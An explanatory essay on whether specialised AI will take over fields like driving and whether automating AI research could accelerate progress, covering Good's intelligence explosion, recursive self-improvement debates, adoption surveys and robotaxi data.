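# Specialised AI in driving, information sorting and weapons, and the automation of technology development

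## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Specialised artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software that people build or train for one kind of task, such as driving a car, ranking the posts in a news feed, or steering a drone onto its target. Forecasts about where such systems lead usually contain two claims, which writers often treat as one.

The field-by-field claim is that specialised AI will take over one area of work after another. Once a system can do a field's central task better or more cheaply than people, its use spreads until machines dominate the field. The standard examples are driving, sorting information and weapons. The claim can hold even if progress in one field doesn't help another.

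The feedback claim is about a single field, the development of technology. AI that develops technology, especially better AI, makes products that are used directly to develop more technology. If machines did this work, progress in AI could speed up, and so could technological change everywhere else.

Either claim could hold without the other. Robotaxis might replace drivers in every city while AI research still moved at the speed of its human researchers, or a company might automate its research while most lorries still had drivers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) mainly forecasts a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances. It describes a less likely case in which a single AI project "goes foom", slang for sudden runaway growth.

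### Specialised systems, general-purpose models and agents

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor illustrates specialisation with the usual example of a chess program that beats the best human players but would fail terribly at driving a car. He adds that no amount of extra learning would let driving software fly an aeroplane safely.

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then summarise a contract, translate a letter or write computer code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other components.

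An AI agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If someone asks for help planning a week in Lisbon, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent can look up trains, compare hotels and make the bookings, checking the result of each step before taking the next.

The line between specialist and generalist is less clear than these definitions suggest. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi and became superhuman at each within 24 hours of practice. Its learning method was fairly general, but every player it produced was a specialist. Developers can also start with a general-purpose model and specialise it through further training, for example on radiological images. "Specialised" is therefore best read as a description of the job a system does. This matters for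 the feedback claim because most of the AI that helps with AI research was not built as a specialist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI company staff using general-purpose models as coding assistants, data generators and graders of other models' answers.

### What "dominate" can mean

The extent to which machines "dominate" a field could be measured by the share of the work they do, or by the share of decisions that take effect without a person approving them. Machines could also be said to dominate a field once no firm or army can compete without them.

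These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same workplace. A programmer who has an AI tool write nearly all the code but reviews every change has handed over most of the tasks but few of the decisions. A spam filter decides where almost every message goes without anyone checking. Greater skill alone does not mean that AI has replaced people. Chess programs have outplayed the world champion for decades, but people still compete in the tournaments because audiences want to watch people play.

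*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes sharper milestones proposed by Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting. They are based on what would happen to a sector's output if either the people or the machines were removed. At "adequacy", machines alone could just barely keep producing. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

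Few industries will run that experiment, so the practical measures are cruder and differ by field. For driving, the clearest measure is the share of trips with nobody at the wheel. For information, it is the share of ranking and removal decisions that no person sees. For weapons, the questions are whether a person decides on each attack and whether a force without AI weapons can still fight one that has them. For AI research, the share of tasks done by AI is easy to count but also easy to misread, since a model can write most of the code while people choose what to build. A better measure is uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a person or an organisation.

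Capability also does not guarantee adoption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

### How a model is made and what the computing power is for

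The feedback claim concerns how AI models are produced, which works roughly as follows. A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected simple processing units. A number called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

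In post-training, developers then train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. Finally, the developers connect the model to tools and filters and release it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

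That account leaves out most of the research. Before a large training run, researchers have to choose the network's design, data mix and training method, and they rarely know whether an idea will help until they try it. So they run experiments, many on smaller models, and discard most of the results.

AI companies use computing power, which the field calls "compute", in three ways. Training compute builds the model that people will use. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether for customers or for AI agents doing research inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and 90% into experiments. They found no data on how much inference compute goes into research. This gap matters because a company that replaced its researchers with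 AI would need inference compute to run the replacements, and would still need experiment compute to test their ideas.

One benefit of research is greater algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Such gains don't require new chip factories, so most versions of the feedback claim start from software.

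### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The feedback claim goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). (Some writers date the paper to 1964. Good's own note, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, explains why: Good gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964.)

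Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough". Gizmodo quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it.

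Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition. One machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than its predecessor. The definition implies that the first machine "could design even better machines", but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next improvement is 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that new ideas may become harder to find or that some input other than intelligence may hold the process back.

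The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010, and called it the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham includes Chalmers's passage among his definitions. The thesis is false in the shrinking series. Whether it is true of AI research is an empirical question, and Good offers no evidence on it in his famous passage.

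Good's premise is also stronger than the feedback claim requires. A machine that was good at designing machines could start the loop even if it was very bad at diplomacy, plumbing and writing novels. This is how an argument about ultraintelligence came to be applied to specialised AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to a text of 2001. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" understands and modifies itself, whereas Good's machine designs other machines. In the post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he argued that a process able to improve other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" once somebody applies it to itself, and that progress on anything like a human scale was extremely unlikely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he started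 from Good's paragraph and asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a mind gains when it uses its earlier gains to improve itself further. This is a better question than whether the process will flatline or FOOM, because the answer can be a matter of degree.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has since broadened in meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, complains that people now apply it to any automation of AI research, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found public figures using the phrase for anything from a slight boost to research up to growth with no human involvement. Ord deliberately adopts the widest sense, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

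| Sense | What has to happen | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any feedback | AI helps somewhere in the making of better AI | Ord; Elon Musk, on METR's reading |
| Accelerating feedback | The feedback is strong enough that the growth rate itself keeps rising | Lambert, on METR's reading |
| Full automation | AI designs and develops its own successor autonomously | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic |
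| Self-rewriting | A running system changes its own algorithm | Yudkowsky in 2008; Lermen |

Whether "Recursive self-improvement has begun" is true therefore depends on which row of the table is meant. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, which is enough for feedback. On full automation, Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet." Their report set off the spread of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and the most widely shared figure was that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. That figure is a share of tasks, so it establishes feedback but does not show whether there is acceleration.

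Full automation and acceleration are easy to confuse, but neither guarantees the other. If a company replaced every researcher with an AI of equal skill, speed and cost, its progress would continue at the same pace. A company could also keep all its researchers and give them tools good enough that it made more progress each year than the year before.

The word "self" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. Current practice at AI companies doesn't clearly answer this, because people and many copies of a model work on a successor while the old model stays as it was. Eric Drexler, in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes a process spread across specialised tools, with no single entity modifying itself.

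Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing hardware or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. This is a property of equations, and Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. People more often use the term loosely, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

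### Chips that help design chips

Feedback by itself is common. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes at length a good example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, given in 2010. Intel uses computers to design microprocessors. Faster chips make those computers more powerful, so they can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work from the hundreds of people who design each chip, which makes the next chip faster still. Although Intel's output directly increased its capacity to produce more, the company did not keep growing far faster than the rest of the economy. Naam observes that its growth, like Google's, slowed in percentage terms as the company got larger.

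Company growth is a weak proxy here because a firm's sales can level off while its chips keep improving quickly. The history of research effort is better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady technical progress required ever more research. The chip loop was real, but it was too weak on its own even to keep progress steady.

Intel's loop was still limited by its number of engineers, because better chips made their work easier but did not produce more of them. Fully automating AI research would remove that limit, because a more efficient model lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. Vinding replies that even a millionfold increase in the agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy.

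## How a field of work passes to AI

A field passes to machines one task at a time. An insurance clerk, for example, reads claims, decides which to pay, calms customers and argues with garages. Software that reads claims well may be very bad at arguing with garages. Even a single task presents several obstacles that must be overcome before people stop doing it, and any of them can delay automation for years.

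### From common cases to a rebuilt workplace

AI handles the common cases in a field first, because it learns from examples and most examples are of ordinary cases. A system can therefore look finished in a demonstration long before it is. The rare cases come later, such as an insurance claim in a foreign currency or two policyholders with the same name and birthday. Each kind of oddity is rare, but a rare case of some kind turns up every day.

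Suppose that a system gets 99.9% of its decisions right and that the clerk's job involves 200 small decisions a day.

| Period | Decisions | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Five-day week | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Year of 250 working days | 50,000 | 50 | Effectively zero |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so when a new form comes into use, an insurer running a thousand copies could get the same wrong answer from all of them.

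Whether 50 errors a year are tolerable depends on what an error costs. Say the clerk earns £200 a day, or £1 per decision, and never errs, while the machine costs 5p per decision. If a mistake costs £100, errors add 10p to the average decision and the machine wins easily. If a mistake costs £5,000, they add £5 and the clerk is far cheaper. The insurer could then pay someone to review each decision. If a review costs 25p and catches nine errors in ten, the total comes to 80p: 5p for the machine, 25p for the reviewer and 50p for the errors that slip through. The machine wins again, but most of the saving has gone. (Real clerks make mistakes too. One who erred as often as the machine would lose to it whatever a mistake cost.)

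A machine that costs less than the wage it replaces may still not be cheaper overall, depending largely on how easily someone can check its output. A programmer can test a piece of code in seconds, but checking a translation takes someone who reads both languages, and a wrong diagnosis may not be discovered for months.

Higher reliability also takes longer to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the insurer needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without an error, which takes 15 working days at the clerk's pace. A limit of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000 decisions, and a limit of one in a hundred thousand requires about 300,000, which takes six years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but if those copies handle real claims, the insurer is relying on the system before establishing that it is reliable enough.

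Tests on old records are quicker but can mislead badly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool from the health-software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. This input revealed the diagnosis in old records, but in hospitals it became available too late for the prediction to be useful.

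A cheap and reliable machine may still not be allowed to act alone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Someone must also be liable for the machine's mistakes. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot is still liable for malpractice, but if the chatbot replaces the doctor, its maker or the hospital must bear that risk or insure against it. Rules can also tighten after an accident. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and new curbs on trading followed.

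The slowest step is often the last, when people rearrange the work around the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an example from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, installing electric motors in factories did little for measured productivity. The gains came when owners laid out whole factories around the production line, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. The insurer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If a claim takes three weeks and the clerk spends ten minutes of that deciding it, a machine that decides instantly saves the customer only ten minutes.

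### Does diffusion set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor base a general forecast on these obstacles. They distinguish four things that people tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the AI code editor as an example of a product and individuals building simple apps as an example of early adoption.

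They argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did, because each stage has its own speed limit. Most of these limits lie outside the technology, in the consequences of real-world mistakes, the knowledge that organisations never write down and the pace at which institutions change. A better model doesn't remove them, so the forecast is meant to hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

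Their evidence is strongest where mistakes hurt people. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They also distrust headline figures on adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

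The fullest reply came from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written largely in the voice of the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without waiting for it. Alexander cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People could not have started using an older risk-scoring tool on their own like this, but a general-purpose model needs no installation or training course, because they can consult it much as they would a colleague.

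Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey of doctors, from the American Medical Association. A majority used AI in that survey too, but the count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures are so far apart that they must measure different things. Neither shows doctors giving up the decision, which is what matters for the field-by-field claim.

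Alexander's argument about who has to adopt AI is stronger. *AI 2027* depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company has skilled users and few regulators to satisfy. The obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals need not slow a laboratory that uses its own model for research. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a footnote to the guide, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

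The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because they could not safely make millions of mistakes on the road. Alexander answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because they needed so many examples, and research could reduce that number.

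That seems right about learning, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of testing needed. A machine that learned to drive in twenty hours would still have to drive a vast number of miles to show that it rarely kills anyone. We license teenagers after one short test because we have a century of experience with teenage drivers, and we would have no such record for the machine.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is spreading slowly because models lack the skills most jobs need, and that blaming slow diffusion is "cope". He reasons that companies hire people all the time, and a model that learned as people do would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's files in minutes and would carry no risk of a bad hire. Patel describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind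 of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objects that the biologist never needed a special training run for that laboratory's slides and another for the next small task, and that jobs consist largely of such tasks.

He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that human-like AI would fit into the economy at once, as skilled immigrants do. The comparison works for much office work, but it fails where the law restricts who can do the job. A surgeon from abroad, for example, can't start operating immediately.

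In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, both camps agreed that AI would spread gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and cheaper. They also agreed that AI would become useful first where a person can reasonably check the work. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris as reliably as a human travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book the wrong city. They disagree about where strong AGI would come from. The *AI 2027* side thinks that automated research could produce it quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would need long contact with the real world. A slow start therefore can't settle the dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026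 reply on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

### What firms reported in 2026

Estimates from 2026 put the share of businesses using AI at about a quarter, more than half or nearly nine in ten, depending on the source and the region covered.

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of every size every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Use is higher among big firms, averaging 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49, according to Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Longer comparisons need care because the survey question changed. The share rose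 from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services, according to Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives the figure of more than half as a share of "all businesses". The figure is based on payments made through Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, so it describes Ramp's customers. Nathan Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) puts the Ramp figure at 55.9% for September and traces the highest figure to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The survey covered 97 countries, not just America, and 36% of its respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

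Adoption figures do not show how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of their firms, and more than two thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%, while employees expected a 0.5% rise in jobs.

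Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Bureau research summarised in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* found that two thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to assist people with tasks.

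Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this, and Patel would predict it too, although the surveys of AI's effects predate the strongest models of late 2026. Slow institutions and missing skills would each leave firms with many AI subscriptions and little change in who does the work, so a survey of firms can't show which is the cause. The adoption rate also doesn't measure what firms use AI for. In health care, the kind of field where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, the rate is 27.6%, above the national average, but a clinic that uses AI for its appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

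### Many services or one model

The field-by-field claim suggests a separate machine for each job. Eric Drexler developed this picture most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), under the name Comprehensive AI Services. Writers on advanced AI had usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler started instead from the work of engineers, whose research and development produces systems that each perform some task. To its users, each system is a service, such as translation.

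Developing AI consists of many tasks, and AI services can take over some of them. As they do, new services arrive faster and cover more kinds of work, until the collection can do almost anything people want done. The collection includes "the service of developing new services". Drexler equated general intelligence with this ability to develop whatever new capability a task requires, so no single system has to possess every skill. Agents are one product among many. He argued that broad abilities are best built by combining well-focused ones, and that an all-purpose agent would offer little that the services did not.

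Since then, developers have mostly built general-purpose models instead. A single model can now translate, which was Drexler's own example of a service, along with doing many other tasks.

Protein design is a harder test of whether general-purpose models can replace specialised ones, because specialised models seemed likely to keep their lead there. In 2025 OpenAI itself used a specialised model for this work. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. In November 2026 the company announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

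GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, did protein design work that had belonged to specialised models, but with a lower success rate. It designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, bound to their target in the laboratory. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, though in a separate experiment. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

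On computer tests, general models sometimes did better than specialised ones. In building a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and the specialised RFdiffusion 27.8%, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how a small molecule fits onto a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%. The general models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and oaoage notes that memorised data may have helped on some tests.

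Drexler was wrong to expect broad ability to come mainly from assembling narrow parts. His description of the workflow has held up better. In the binding experiment, a general model did the inventive step and used narrower tools for the rest. Patel also describes AI companies paying for training exercises that teach an AI to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, one skill after another. This is much like developing services, except that they all end up inside the same AI model. It is hard to say what would refute Drexler outright, since he allowed for services "both narrow and broad", and a general-purpose model can count as a very broad service.

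### Why specialised systems persist

For many jobs, the choice between a general-purpose model and a specialised one depends on the number of decisions to be made. Suppose a general-purpose model costs 1p per decision, while a small specialised one costs a hundredth of a penny but takes £500,000 to build. The specialised model saves 0.99p per decision, so it recovers its building cost after about 50 million decisions. A large email service filtering spam makes that many within a day, but Patel's biologist, who looks at perhaps 20,000 dots a year, would need 2,500 years.

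Cars and drones also can't rely on the largest models, which run in distant data centres, because a car has to brake within a fraction of a second and a drone may lose its radio link. Both need software small and fast enough to run on board.

Reliability is another reason to use specialised systems. A system that takes a fixed set of measurements and returns one of four answers is easier to test than one that accepts any question and can reply with anything. Its owner can also keep the tested version unchanged for years, whereas the supplier of a rented general-purpose model may replace it. Social media feeds run on increasingly general machine learning but still depend on hand-written code for business rules and much else. Narayanan and Kapoor put the total at around a million lines.

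General-purpose models could even increase the number of specialised systems, because they can write code and prepare training data. If an AI agent could build the biologist's macrophage detector for £100 instead of £500,000, the detector would pay for itself after about 10,000 dots, or six months' work. Patel's objection to training a separate system for every small task depends on people having to build each one. They would not have to if an AI service could develop new services, as Drexler describes.

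## Driving

By late 2026, thousands of driverless cars were carrying passengers, mostly in American and Chinese cities. The largest American fleet appears to crash much less often than human drivers do, but it still accounts for a tiny share of all driving.

### From sensors to steering

An automated car repeats the same cycle many times a second. It records its surroundings with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software turns the signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software compares paths the car could take and picks one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable. Control software converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

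Suppose a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van. She will probably swing out around it, but she might stop. The planner has to slow the car early enough to be safe in both cases, before anyone can tell which she will do.

Mistakes can arise when one stage passes its results to the next. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software switched between labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never registered that she was crossing the road.

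Systems trained "end to end" replace these fixed handovers with one neural network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Developers train it on recordings of human driving, often with further practice in simulation. The network can use details that no engineer thought to put on the list of objects, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. But its faults are harder to trace, and retraining it to fix one may introduce another. Good drivers also rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and a small error can lead the network into situations that were never in its training data.

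Tesla's design is close to this and relies on cameras. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also uses large neural networks, but combines them with lidar, radar and explicit intermediate steps.

### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
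| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May look away, but takes over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing | Waymo's robotaxis |
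| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | None so far |

The hard step is from Level 2, where a person catches the system's mistakes, to Level 4, where nobody does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the rate for human drivers in four American urban areas at 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. If a Level 2 system made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a year, and might well conclude that the car could drive itself. If nobody stepped in and each of those mistakes caused a crash, the car would crash about 25 times as often as human drivers do.

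People also tend to supervise a system less carefully as it improves, since someone who hasn't had to intervene for months stops paying attention. The safety driver in Uber's car was looking at a phone. A driverless car has no person to rely on when something breaks, so it needs to be able to stop safely by itself.

### Maps, boundaries and remote help

Level 4 cars avoid many difficult cases by driving only in permitted places and conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain". Waymo surveys an area before opening there and gives its cars a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the software only has to deal with whatever moves or has changed. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that in September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars covering over 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, but only about 100 cars covering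 130 square kilometres in Dallas. In October the company was expanding its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five markets, according to Fred Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

The range of conditions in which driverless cars operate can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and began returning them only at the end of July. Driving in snow is largely untested, because the five areas in Waymo's safety data get very little of it, but the service opened to the public in September in Denver, where snow is common.

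When a driverless car can't make sense of a scene, it can ask a person in a control centre for help. Waymo's remote staff give information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the regulator's count of stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026. There were 161,824, about four per 100 rides or one every 206 miles. If each stop took two minutes, an average of two or three staff would be busy at any moment across the state. That is too few to be secretly driving the cars, although the cars still need their help.

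That dependence caused trouble in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymos sent so many requests for confirmation at once that replies were delayed. Stalled cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service.

### How much driving is driverless

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. Its September openings brought its total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

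Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second. September was still a record month, with 50% more rides than the previous September. Hubbard suggests that the freeway pause explains the quarterly decline.

The Chinese search company Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that it had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. The 30 cities include some, such as London, where it is still testing, and the distance is for "autonomous" driving, which may not all have been driverless.

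Tesla started later and has grown quickly from a small base. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by early September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). By November it ran cars without monitors in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). In October, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared the race with Waymo over after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one week against Waymo's 406,000, though Waymo's figure was a weekly average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo drove 3.90 million miles a week and Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

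Driverless lorries have come more slowly. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer.

Waymo's average week and Tesla's best week add up to about 4.5 million miles, equivalent to 230 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to the 2022 total that Waymo uses. The two fleets account for about 0.007% of American driving, or one mile in 14,000. This share overstates how much transport they provide, because 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard.

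If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year, roughly as they do now, the fleet would cover a billion miles a year, or one in every 3,200 miles driven in America. It would take 32 million such cars to do half of all American driving. If driverless mileage doubled every year from its present level, it would reach that half in about 13 years. Waymo has recently grown faster than that, and its mileage in spring 2026 was running at about five times the 2024 rate. But early growth came from filling a few dense cities with taxis, and most driving is in people's own cars, often in places where taxis wait a long time between fares.

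### Are the cars safer?

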